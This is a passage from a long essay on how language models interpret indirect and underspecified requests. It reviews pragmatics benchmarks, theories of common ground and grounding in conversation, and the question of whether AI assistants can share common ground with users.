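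A model can choose the right interpretation of a remark without getting it from the remark. To check for this, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, asked each model whether an implied belief was true or false, first with the remark and its context, then without either.

One of the test remarks is "Some places nail them for tax", which implies that not all places do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100% on items like this one without seeing the remarks. Guessing could be enough, because "not all places do" is a safe guess about almost anything places do. A perfect score on these items is therefore no evidence that a model has inferred anything from the word "some".

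Models also did fairly well on invented conversations when they didn't have the evidence. Most of these conversations came from other researchers' published test sets, including Hu's, so newer models may have been trained on them. Stock examples are risky for the same reason. "Can you pass the salt?" appears in so many discussions of indirect requests that a model could have learned that it is a request without being able to interpret a new question.

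### The same words in different contexts

Researchers can guard against this by keeping the words fixed and changing the context. If the right answer changes with the context, a model cannot find it by remembering what the sentence usually means.

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 120 pairs of items in which the same sentence has a direct meaning in one context and an indirect meaning in the other. In one pair, a wife asks her husband about the weather and he replies, "It's nice outside." In the second context, she says those words to him after he has spent the day lying on the sofa, to suggest that they go out. Each item offers four speech acts to choose from, including both the direct and the indirect one. A model that interpreted every sentence literally would get all the direct items right and all the indirect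 ones wrong.

The 12 models, from late 2023 and early 2024, mostly leaned that way. Mistral-medium was right on 88% of the direct items and 46% of the indirect ones, while the 52 people in the study scored 75% and 80%. Only Claude 3 Opus had a pattern like the human one, with 69% and 75%. It also had the best overall score of the models, 72%, compared with 78% for people.

Indirect requests and suggestions were hardest for people and for nearly all the models. People scored 72% on them, Claude 3 Opus 63% and Mistral-large 38%. Koo and colleagues think the difficulty comes from statements of fact. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request. But when a restaurant employee told people in the queue "It's sold out", all 52 people and all 12 models took this as information, while the researchers had counted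 it as a suggestion to eat elsewhere. When everyone misses the official answer, that answer is more likely to be wrong than the readers are, and a model that chose it would have been less like a person.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, used more contexts for each question. They had GPT-4o write short scenes in which someone asks an everyday question for different purposes, then asked people which comment the speaker was implying. In one item, a timid house guest speaks to the host, who is sitting beside an open, draughty window. The guest asks, "Don't you feel cold?" The options are:

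- You should put on a jacket.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- Please close the window.
- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

The last option, the literal question, is possible but doesn't account for the open window or the guest's timidity. The open window explains why the guest would be cold and what they would want done about it. The host is sitting next to it and can easily close it, which meets Searle's condition that the hearer be able to do the act. A timid guest would also hesitate to tell a host what to do, which explains the indirect wording.

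"Please close the window" is the best answer because the other options fit less well. A jacket for the host would not keep the guest warm, and it would be odd for a guest to offer to turn on someone else's heater while the window is open. The comment about cruelty only makes sense if "cold" means heartless, but the host hasn't done anything heartless.

A different scene would change the answer. If a host with one hand on the thermostat asked a shivering guest the same question, she would be offering to turn on the heater. If a father asked it of a son leaving the house in a T-shirt, he would be telling him to put on a jacket. Arai and Ren used the question's literal meaning and its meanings in other scenes as the wrong options, so the question alone is not enough to identify the right answer.

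The main comparison used 400 of the harder items from a set of 819 on which at least four of five people agreed. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 scored 62%, and people averaged 88%.

This gap overstates how far models fall short on ordinary questions. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82%. People also had an advantage because their own consensus decided the right answer. When at least four of five people agree on every item, their average score can't fall below 80%.

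Many of the models' mistakes were non-literal readings, which makes the mistakes more informative than the total scores. In one scene, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume. A model read too much into the parent's expression and missed the request, choosing instead an apology for ignoring the child's love of music. In another scene, people understood that an older sibling was offering to carry the shopping, while models interpreted the remark as condescending.

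A model that over-interprets in this way could also misread Ana's message. It might take "Clean up the contact list" as a reproach to Ben for the last mailing and reply with an apology instead of removing the duplicates.

Each scene also gives the model, in a sentence or so, the relevant facts that a hearer would normally have to identify, such as the open window. An equivalent item for Ana would state that the last mailing reached many people twice and then offer F, D and X as options. Most current models would probably choose D. With only her message and the file, a model would first have to find out about the double mailing and think of D itself.

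### When the speaker takes it back

Since a speaker can cancel an implicature, a hearer who has understood one should also notice when it no longer holds. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested both abilities with 271 items. For example, someone on the telephone says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play golf near home. The remark "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" then cancels that suggestion.

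The table shows how often people and the best model for each kind of item recognised the implicature before anyone cancelled it.

| Kind of implicature | Items | People (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100 | 100 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Unstated causal links in news articles | 31 | 90 | 94 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Invented conversations | 144 | 91 | 81 (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
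| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78 | 60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

On the real conversations, the other leading models scored below 50%. The right answer to these questions was always "true", so these models usually answered "false" rather than simply guessing. They may have missed the hint, or they may have treated living near a golf course as too little evidence that someone plays golf.

The researchers also scored people more leniently than models. They counted an implicature as recognised if people rated the belief as more likely than their own average rating, and half the items in that average included a remark that cancelled the implicature. A model had to favour "true" outright. Part of the gap in the last row may therefore come from this difference in scoring.

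For the second step, they counted a success only if the model first accepted the implied belief and then became less sure of it after the cancelling remark. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, succeeded on 76% of the invented conversations and 40% of the real ones, compared with 90% and 72% for people. The second half of the task was much easier on its own. In real conversations, the model became less sure after 84% of the cancelling remarks, compared with 92% for people. It failed mainly because it had not accepted the implied belief before the cancelling remark.

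This is mildly reassuring for someone in Ana's position. If she adds "but leave the duplicates, because Tom is merging those tonight", a model will probably become less inclined to remove them, though this isn't certain. Even when the researchers replaced the cancelling remark with an outright denial of the implied belief, most models missed some cases outside the "some" items.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. After an irrelevant remark in a real conversation, GPT-5.4 kept its belief 96% of the time, but it responded correctly to only 32% of the remarks that should have strengthened the belief. These figures are hard to compare because the model could keep its belief just by staying on the same side of the question, whereas a strengthened belief required its estimated probability to rise. The researchers estimated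 that probability from ten answers per item, so it could not rise if all ten were already "true".

### From interpretation to action

In the tests described so far, the models only had to choose an answer. Hota and Jokinen also looked at how models reply. They wrote 30 prompts of three kinds: indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance, and expressions of feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is an indirect request for guidance.

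Fifty-one people and five models first sorted the prompts into the three kinds. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people on 26 of the 30 prompts, while GPT-3.5 agreed on only 10, as expected from guessing. On the median prompt, 72% of people chose the majority label, so GPT-4o probably matched the majority more often than a typical participant did.

The researchers then tested whether users prefer replies that take the implicature into account. For each prompt, they had a model reply once as usual and once after being given a short definition of the kind of implicature involved. Another 84 people rated single replies for relevance and quality on a five-point scale, without knowing whether the model had been given the definition. They rated replies written with the definition somewhat higher. For the indirect requests for guidance, the gain was about 0.25 points in relevance and 0.4 in quality.

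Finally, 29 people compared pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the definition in 68% of 290 choices. This percentage is weak evidence of how often users in general would prefer such replies, because the researchers used only ten pairs, drawn at random from cases where ratings of the two replies had differed by more than two points.

The higher ratings are better evidence, because they cover all the prompts. They suggest that people notice when a reply addresses what they wanted. But the definition specified what kind of thing the user wanted, so the experiment shows that giving models this information is useful and doesn't show that they can infer it themselves. The experiment also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2.

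In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether email assistants do the same work when the user words the same request differently, which is closer to Ana's situation. They had a model rewrite each request in several styles. The indirect versions replaced a question or command with a hint, a stated need, an expression of uncertainty or an observation. Ana's indirect version might be "I'm worried people will get two letters again on Friday." They also used fixed rules to produce versions in four varieties of English.

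Their main model was GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest in these studies. It had to answer questions from an archive of emails and carry out tasks in two test sets, ToolTalk and WorkBench. The first row of the table gives its percentage score with the original wording, and the other rows show how many points it gained or lost.

| Wording | Questions about emails | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
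| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |

Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered all three scores, though the Singapore English dialect did too. The losses were largest where the model had to act. On ToolTalk, indirect wording also lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 20 points and Kimi K2.6's by 14, so the problem is not limited to one model.

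When GPT-5.6 Terra failed, it mostly did too little. When ToolTalk requests were worded indirectly, the share of required actions it took fell by 11 percentage points, but its rate of wrong actions did not change significantly. A user could easily miss this kind of failure, because the assistant might send a fluent reply about Friday's mailing without ever opening the contact list.

The formal versions usually kept the verb that named the task but often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could remove the duplicates." On WorkBench, the share of tasks on which the model took no action rose from 0.4% to 12.2% with formal wording. So an assistant can do less when a request is very polite, even if the user names the action. Clark's merchants were also sensitive to wording, but most still gave the caller the information she wanted.

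Chen and colleagues compared each model's performance across different wordings but did not compare models with people, so a human assistant might also do less after a hint than after an instruction. An automatic check required every rewritten request to ask for the same thing as the original, and two of the researchers agreed completely about this on a sample of 120. But a hint is clearer to someone who has read the plain version, and the assistant saw only the hint. On WorkBench, the scoring also counts a task as failed if the assistant stops to ask what the user wants.

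Even so, the result adds something to the large drop that Huang and colleagues found when users left their goals unclear. Part of the information was missing in that study, whereas the researchers here tried to keep all of it and change only how the user expressed it.

### Do matching answers show understanding?

Researchers disagree about what a high score on these tests would mean. Kang uses human interpretation as the "gold standard" and treats models that come closer to it as more competent at pragmatics. There is a good case for this approach. Clark judged what his merchants had understood by their replies on the telephone, without needing direct evidence of their thoughts. If a model gives the same answers as people across many new contexts, it seems unfair to demand evidence that nobody demands of the merchants.

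On the opposing view, which follows Grice, a hearer has to recognise the speaker's intention. A model might choose "Please close the window" without recognising that intention, only because open windows and complaints of cold often appear near that request in its training text. Hota and Jokinen think their results fit the modest claim that a prompt can guide models towards better replies, but they warn against treating this as evidence of stable, human-like reasoning.

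This view can demand too much, though. Ben probably doesn't run through Grice's seven steps before he removes the duplicates, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to do so. But it seems fair to require that the model's answer depend on what the speaker knows and wants, not just on which words and objects appear together.

Researchers could test part of this by varying what the speaker knows. Suppose a model is told about the complaints over double letters. In one version of an item, Ana knows about them too. In the other, they all went to Ben, who never told her. Her words and the file are the same in both. A model that infers what she means should be much less confident of D in the second version, while one that merely connects "mailing" with "duplicates" would give the same answer both times. None of the studies above isolates the speaker's knowledge in this way.

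Most of the items also have no real speaker with an intention to recognise. GPT-4o made up the timid guest, and a group of readers decided what the guest meant. The telephone conversations had real speakers, but trained linguists and online raters judged what they implied. So these tests measure agreement with onlookers. Anyone who equates understanding with human agreement would have to reject the official answer to the restaurant item, while anyone who equates it with recognising an intention could not check that answer, because there is no real employee to ask. Ana, by contrast, could tell a researcher afterwards whether she had wanted the duplicates removed.

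The results do settle some narrower claims. Recent language models don't always take people literally. They interpret many indirect questions as people do and sometimes read in more than people would. A high score on test items about the word "some" doesn't show that a model inferred anything from the remark. The wording of a request also affects how much of the task some 2026 models do.

But none of the scores shows whether a model attributes an intention to the speaker. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe their measures as necessary for understanding but not necessarily sufficient. Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set of everyday questions rose from 41% to 73% when Arai and Ren added guidance on how to interpret the speaker, so its first score partly reflected how they had asked the questions.

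## What common ground is and how people build it

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground between them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground, Bart Geurts imagines Betty emailing two friends, Fred and Barney, that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails them separately, both know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends one email to both, each can see that the other has the news. Fred could then ask Barney, "Shall we take her to lunch?" and Barney would know he meant Betty.

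Ana and Ben could know about the double mailing in either of these ways. Suppose some donors rang Ana to complain about getting two letters, others rang Ben, and Ana and Ben never discussed the calls. Both know that the list contains duplicates, but Ana can't expect "clean up the contact list" to remind Ben of them, because as far as she knows, he hasn't heard about the problem. She could expect it to remind him if they had gone through the complaints together on Monday.

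Knowing what the other person knows may not be enough either. Suppose Ben overheard one of Ana's calls, so he knows that she knows about the duplicates. Ana doesn't know he was listening, so she still has no reason to rely on his knowing about them. Then Tom tells her that Ben overheard. Now Ana and Ben each believe that they both know about the duplicates. But Ben doesn't know what Tom told her, so he thinks Ana believes he is unaware of them. If he reasons carefully, he will conclude that she would have mentioned the duplicates if she had meant them.

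### What people believe or accept

An early formal account treats common ground as a container of information. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, the container is a context set, which is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) that fit everything the parties take for granted. If Betty and Barney agree that it will stay dry today, their context set contains only worlds where it does. If Betty then says it will be warm enough to swim, and Barney accepts this, the set no longer includes worlds where it is too cold.

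Geurts objects that the same set of worlds could also represent what Betty and Barney each believe separately, so it doesn't capture the difference between the two email cases. Requests raise another problem, because Ana isn't describing how things are. Paul Portner proposed in 2007 that people also keep a "to-do list", to which a command adds an item. Geurts considers such additions to the theory ad hoc. This one would also give Ben little help, since the new item on his list would be "clean up the contact list".

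Many accounts therefore define common ground by what people believe about each other. For Bach and Harnish, a speaker and hearer mutually believe something when three conditions hold:

1. Both believe it.
2. Both believe that condition 1 holds.
3. Both believe that condition 2 holds.

After Tom's remark, Ana and Ben meet the first two conditions but not the third. This three-condition definition is bounded, because it stops after a fixed number of levels. Bach and Harnish allow that spies might need a fourth. On the unbounded definition, the levels never end.

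Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, first treats common ground as unbounded mutual belief, then loosens this account because people often talk on the basis of things they don't believe. On his definition, something is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. The higher levels still require belief, because people can rely on a pretence only if they believe the others are going along with it.

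In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the glass contains Perrier, but he also knows which man she means, so he may let the mistake pass. Ben could do the same if Ana called the file "Tom's list" and he knew Tom had nothing to do with it.

Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties take different things for granted. In the martini case, Bob can repair the context alone because he can see exactly what Alice has got wrong. But suppose Alice gestures towards several women and says "She is the senior senator from California." Bob realises that she thinks it is obvious which woman she means, but it isn't obvious to him, so he can't simply go along with her assumption. The temporary worker is in the same position if she realises that Ana is relying on some shared knowledge of what is wrong with the list, because she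 still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

### What people could infer, and what they owe each other

In their book on relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson replace belief with a weaker condition, being manifest. A fact is manifest to someone at a given time if she can then represent it mentally and accept it as true or probably true, even if she hasn't thought of it yet. The facts manifest to a person make up her cognitive environment. When two people share a cognitive environment, and it is manifest to them that they share it, every fact in it is mutually manifest. If Ana and Ben are looking at the same screen with the list sorted by surname, the repeated names are mutually manifest even before either of them notices one.

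The philosopher David Lewis based common ground on reasons for belief in his 1969 book on convention. On his account, a fact is common ground for a group in a certain situation if three conditions hold:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that they are in that situation.
2. The situation gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe this.
3. The situation gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

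Monday's discussion of the complaints could be such a situation for Ana and Ben. They both had reason to believe that it was taking place. It gave each of them reason to believe that the other had such a reason, and it gave them both reason to believe that people got two letters. Lewis argued that, if people are rational and share enough background, these conditions generate an endless series of reasons: everyone has reason to believe the fact, reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on. People may form only the first few of the corresponding beliefs. If Ben wasn't paying attention, he may have formed none of them, even though he had reason to.

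Geurts has also developed an account based on commitments, which hold between people. Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Fred is now committed to Barney to its being true, so he can't go on to talk as if there had been no squirrel. If Barney says "okay", he normally takes on the same commitment to Fred. If he doubts Fred's eyesight, he can acknowledge Fred's commitment without sharing it. Geurts writes "*x* is committed to *y* to the truth of *p*" as C*xy*(*p*) and proposes one principle:

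If C*xy*(*p*), then C*yx*(C*xy*(*p*)).

One person can have a commitment to another only if the other accepts that the first has it. By applying this principle repeatedly, he derives an endless series of commitments from any commitment that two people share. On this definition, two people can't share a commitment by accident, though they can share a belief that way, as Fred and Barney did after the separate emails.

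What people believe can differ from what they have committed themselves to. A driver stopped for speeding asks the police officer whether there is "any way we can settle this right now". Both understand that he is offering a bribe, and each may know that the other understands it, but he hasn't committed himself to having offered one. Ana may be doing something similar if she avoids the word "duplicates" out of tact. Conversely, a liar is committed to something she doesn't believe.

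Geurts suggests that these accounts are complementary, and they do seem to suit different questions about Ana's request. Ben's beliefs, including his beliefs about what Ana believes, help predict what he will do. Whether Ana can fairly blame him for leaving the duplicates in depends more on what he had reason to believe, or on what he had committed himself to on Monday.

### The regress objection

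According to Geurts (2024), in *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce described the endless series in the early twentieth century. Peirce wrote that if two people met, one would know certain things, know that the other knew them, know that the other knew that he knew them, and so on without limit.

Sperber and Wilson objected that this can't describe real conversation. To tell mutual knowledge from knowledge they merely share, a speaker and hearer would have to make infinitely many checks in the time it takes to produce and understand an utterance. Clark argues that even stopping after four levels doesn't help much. With two people, the four levels contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 propositions, 30 in all. With three people the total is 120, and with nine tourists and a guide it is over 11,000.

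One reply is that nobody has to check or store the levels one by one. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Clark captures their common ground in a single statement, *x*: each of them believes that they both expect to meet there at noon and that *x* is true. Because *x* refers to itself, people can unpack it into as many levels as they need. Geurts makes a similar point by writing an unbounded definition in 31 characters.

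But he thinks another problem remains. If common ground consists of infinitely many beliefs, people must actually have all of them, even if the whole set can be described briefly. Whether that is possible depends on what beliefs are, which philosophers dispute. Stephen Schiffer tried to solve this by treating most of the levels as implicit knowledge. For example, an Oxford don who has never considered whether his grandmother was married to Mussolini still knows that she wasn't. Geurts answers that the don would say so at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily claim to know something at the seventy-sixth level.

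A formal logic of belief can generate all the levels from a model with only a few possible worlds. But in that logic people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras's theorem.

Lewis's account avoids the difficulty, since a person can have reason to believe something she has never thought about, and she can be committed to it in a similar way. Bounded mutual belief avoids it too. Clark's totals are less worrying for Ana and Ben than they look, because they need to think about a higher level only when something goes wrong there, as it did after Tom's remark. So the objection is serious for unbounded mutual belief as a description of what people have in their heads, but most of the other definitions withstand it.

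### How people judge what they share

In practice, people look for a reason to think that information is shared. Clark and Catherine Marshall distinguished three kinds in 1981: belonging to the same community, perceiving something together, and having talked about it earlier.

Once two people mutually believe that they are both paediatricians, they can take a great deal of medical knowledge for granted. Clark describes several ways people find out which communities someone belongs to. A friend may mention a shared interest when introducing two people, or a visitor who needs directions may first ask a stranger, "Are you from around here?" Accents and clothes also offer clues. Sometimes people find out by luck, as when Clark noticed a book of Mozart sonatas on a new colleague's piano and said that he had played some of them, which led to a lively conversation.

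Stalnaker illustrates shared perception with a power cut. Two people are sitting together when the lights go out, and it immediately becomes common belief between them that the lights are out. If they also both take it for granted that the clocks stop when the power fails, it becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped. Speech works similarly. When Ana says something to Ben across a table, they can both take it for granted that she has said it, even if he disagrees.

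Clark distinguishes communal from personal common ground. Communal common ground is what people share as members of a community. It is general and rests on knowledge of how things usually work. Personal common ground is what people share through joint experience. It concerns particular people, places and times, and rests mainly on memories of events.

The temporary worker has quite a lot of communal common ground with Ana. They both know what a mailing is, and that sending someone the same letter twice wastes money. That shared knowledge makes F and D reasonable things to do to a contact list, but she can't learn about the complaints from it. Ben has the same general knowledge, plus Monday's discussion.

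Any of these bases can mislead. Someone who works for a charity may never have handled a mailing, and Ben may not have been listening on Monday. According to Clark, some bases are stronger evidence than others, so people often have to judge how much they can safely leave out.

### Presenting and accepting

Ana can't add something to common ground just by sending it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked what he meant. They call the work of reaching that point grounding, and divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases:

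- Presentation: the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that if the hearer gives strong enough evidence of understanding, he can believe that she has understood.
- Acceptance: the hearer gives that evidence, assuming that once he registers it, he will believe that she has understood.

The speaker and hearer aim to reach a mutual belief that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes. Until then, she may not have noticed that he spoke, may have noticed but not heard the words correctly, or may have heard them correctly but not understood what he meant. Similarly, the temporary worker can read every word of Ana's message but may not understand what Ana meant.

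Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't assume that silence means understanding. The most obvious evidence is an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh" or a nod. A suitable reply is often better evidence, because it shows how the hearer took the words. In a Marx Brothers routine, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him. He warns her that he is ticklish, and she realises she has to rephrase the question. The most basic evidence is that the hearer keeps paying attention.

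People can acknowledge an utterance by continuing to pay attention or by taking a suitable next turn, neither of which needs a separate acknowledgement of its own. Otherwise there would be another regress, because every acknowledgement would be an utterance that needed acknowledging, and nobody could ever stop. For example, someone who answers a question correctly has shown that she understood it and has already moved the conversation on.

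People lose some of this evidence when they email. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who emails Michael a plan to meet at a restaurant. Michael replies before he starts looking for a cab, and if Don hears nothing, he may telephone.

If Ben replies "Will do", Ana learns that he has her message and thinks he understands it, but not which reading he has chosen. The temporary worker could send the same reply and then spend all afternoon correcting capitals. "I'll take the duplicates out tonight" is much better evidence of how Ben read the request, and is only a few words longer.

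Clark and Brennan also use this process to explain why speakers are often vague or untidy. They propose that the two parties try to minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. A speaker may offer a rough version and let the hearer help to improve it. An older view held that speakers spend no more effort than they need to produce words the hearer will readily understand, but people in conversation are short of time, make mistakes, and sometimes don't know enough about the hearer to choose the right words.

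On this view, an underspecified request may sometimes be only the first step in settling what to do. Ana might reasonably send Ben a short message, expecting him to ask if he needs more. In many of the theories in earlier sections, by contrast, a request is finished when the speaker stops, and the hearer has to work out the rest.

### How descriptions get shorter

Once partners have accepted a description, they can use it again. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes an experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures cut from black paper. One student, the director, had the figures in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the matching set in that order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task until they had done it six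 times, with a new order each time.

In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure, spread over 3.7 turns. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". The change from "a person" to "the ice skater" is typical, and fits the idea that the pair had come to treat the description as settled. Pairs placed 18% of figures with one simple description and an immediate acceptance in the first round, and 84% in the last. Only 2% of placements were wrong.

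Descriptions also got shorter within each round, partly because fewer figures remained to choose from. If that were the only reason, the decline should have been equally steep in the first and sixth rounds. But directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position in the first round, and only 0.4 fewer in the sixth.

Practice could explain some of the shortening too. By the sixth round, a director had described each figure five times and might have been briefer with anyone. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argues that to show an effect of common ground, a study must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. The figure experiment doesn't do this, but there is other evidence that the partner matters. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that in an earlier study by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, people shortened their descriptions only if the listener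 could speak in return. Michael Schober and Clark found in 1989 that people who overheard a director and matcher but couldn't join in placed fewer figures correctly than the matcher did. The overhearers heard the same words, but nobody adjusted the descriptions to make sure the overhearers understood.

Ana's message may also be a late-round description. Perhaps the first time she asked Ben to prepare the list, she wrote a paragraph about repeated names and households with two entries, and he asked a couple of questions. After several mailings, "clean up the contact list" is enough for him. The temporary worker arrives after those mailings and sees only the short version.

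### Considering what the speaker can't see

If hearers used only common ground, they would never consider a reading that depended on something the speaker didn't know. Keysar, Barr and colleagues tested this in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000) by tracking where people looked as they followed instructions.

A participant and a director sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots holding objects. Some slots had backs, so only the participant could see what was in them. The director was a research assistant following a script, though participants believed he was another volunteer. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles of different sizes, but the director could see only the two larger ones. When he told the participant to move "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of those two. In the comparison condition, the hidden slot held something irrelevant,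 such as a toy monkey.

Twenty people took part in the first experiment and 40 in the second. In the second, participants put the objects in the hidden slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew that the director couldn't see those objects.

| | First: hidden object fits | First: hidden object irrelevant | Second: hidden object fits | Second: hidden object irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
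| Average total time looking at it (ms) | 420 | 178 | 452 | 106 |
| Median time to settle on the right object (ms) | 2,767 | 2,067 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| Trials in which people reached for the hidden object | 23% | 0% | 20% | one trial |

Most people who reached for the hidden object went on to move it, doing so in 17% of trials in the first experiment and 15% in the second. The other times they reached for it, they corrected themselves before moving it.

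Keysar and colleagues conclude that hearers sometimes interpret words from their own point of view and then use common ground to correct the result. They suggest that this saves effort, and that it usually works because speakers choose words to suit their hearers and can correct mistakes they notice. But participants took some account of the director's view. In the second experiment, they looked more at shared objects than at hidden ones in the five seconds before the critical instruction. Keysar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether common ground partly influences the first interpretation or doesn't influence it at all.

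The task also made the hidden object unusually tempting, because the hidden candle matched "small" better than the other two did. Participants had to set aside both what they could see and what the words fitted best. In 2003, Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell removed this difference in fit by making the hidden object identical to the intended one. The hidden object still interfered, but participants were more likely to look at the shared one from the start. This suggests that hearers use common ground straight away, along with other information.

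The dispute continued in 2008, when Dale Barr, one of Keysar's co-authors, reported that listeners expect a speaker to mention something shared, but once they hear a word, an object hidden from the speaker with a similar name distracts them as much as a shared one. In the abstract of a later talk, *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, Tanenhaus himself calls the evidence that people act egocentrically "striking". The researchers agree more than this exchange suggests, because both sides' experiments show that people take some account of what the speaker knows but can't fully put aside what only they know.

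If Ana had never heard about the complaints, Ben would be in much the same position as the participant with the third candle. The duplicates might still come to mind as soon as he read her message. The candle experiments suggest that people sometimes fail to correct for this, even when they hid the object themselves a few minutes earlier.

### Which human reader?

An ideal reader, who considers only what is common ground, would never reach for the hidden candle, but real participants did so in about a fifth of the trials. A model with the same error rate would match people on this task and still fall well short of the ideal. Researchers who call something "human-level" therefore need to specify whether they mean what people do or what people should do according to a theory. The task was also designed to produce this error, so its error rate can't serve as an estimate for ordinary requests.

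For the normative claim, the case for copying people's errors is even weaker. Ben might read Ana's message in light of a complaint she has never seen, but she gains nothing if an assistant does the same.

A fair comparison also depends on whether the human reader can reply. The pairs in the figure experiment made few errors, but they could talk until both were satisfied. A test that shows people one message and asks what it means doesn't let them do this, so it may underestimate how well they would do in Ben's job.

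## Whether language models share common ground with their users

Ana and Ben built up their common ground over several mailings, and either could ask the other when something was unclear. Suppose Ana now sends her message to an assistant that runs on a language model. A sceptic may doubt that the two have any common ground, and conclude that the assistant can't read her request as Ben does:

1. Reading an underspecified request as people do draws on common ground with the speaker.
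2. Common ground consists of certain attitudes or commitments that the parties have towards each other.
3. Language models do not have these attitudes or commitments.
4. So language models do not read requests as people do.

### Could the assistant just predict what Ana has in mind?

If the assistant finds the donors' complaints in Ana's mailbox and removes the duplicates, it reaches the same interpretation as Ben without sharing any history with Ana. Frank and Goodman's formula allows for this.

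But the assistant needs to estimate what Ana is taking for granted, including what she thinks it can see. If it considers only what would be good for Friday's mailing, it might act on a complaint that she has never seen, much as people reached for the hidden candle. If Ana believes that the assistant sees only the file, and has taken that into account, she is probably asking for something that the file makes obvious.

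Ana may have written with the double mailing in mind and forgotten that the assistant wasn't there. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a 1991 study by Robert Krauss and Susan Fussell, where people describing abstract figures overestimated how much their listeners shared with them. If Ana made this mistake, a reader could reach D by predicting it, but not by using only what was actually common ground.

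So finding the intended reading doesn't strictly require common ground. But the assistant's ability to predict what Ana means doesn't give her a good reason to keep her message short. She can leave the duplicates out of a message to Ben because they discussed them on Monday, and she can remind him if he forgets. She can judge the assistant only by how well it has done before. That may be enough for routine work, as it is with a spam filter, but she can't tell from it when today's request depends on something the assistant lacks.

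A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, retold in Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), helps show how a suitable reply can fail to create common ground. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, they may never notice. But suppose one castaway asks the other to light a fire if a ship passes, and the octopus replies "I will". The castaway who asked now relies on an arrangement that the other knows nothing about, so nobody will light the fire.

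An assistant that can edit the contact list is better placed than the octopus, because it can do what it says in its reply. Still, the example shows a distinction that the first premise misses. A hearer can work out what a speaker wants by prediction alone, but the speaker can count on the hearer only if some relation holds between them.

### What would each account require?

Suppose Ana types "The last mailing reached a lot of people twice", and the assistant replies "Understood, I'll bear that in mind." Whether the double mailing is now common ground depends on which account of common ground we use.

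Mutual belief requires the assistant to believe that people got two letters, and to believe that Ana believes it too. If having a belief is mostly a matter of answering and acting in suitable ways, the assistant may have both beliefs while it continues to do so. If belief requires consciousness or a history of dealing with the world, the assistant probably has neither. Even if it has both, the belief is mutual only if Ana thinks the assistant has them.

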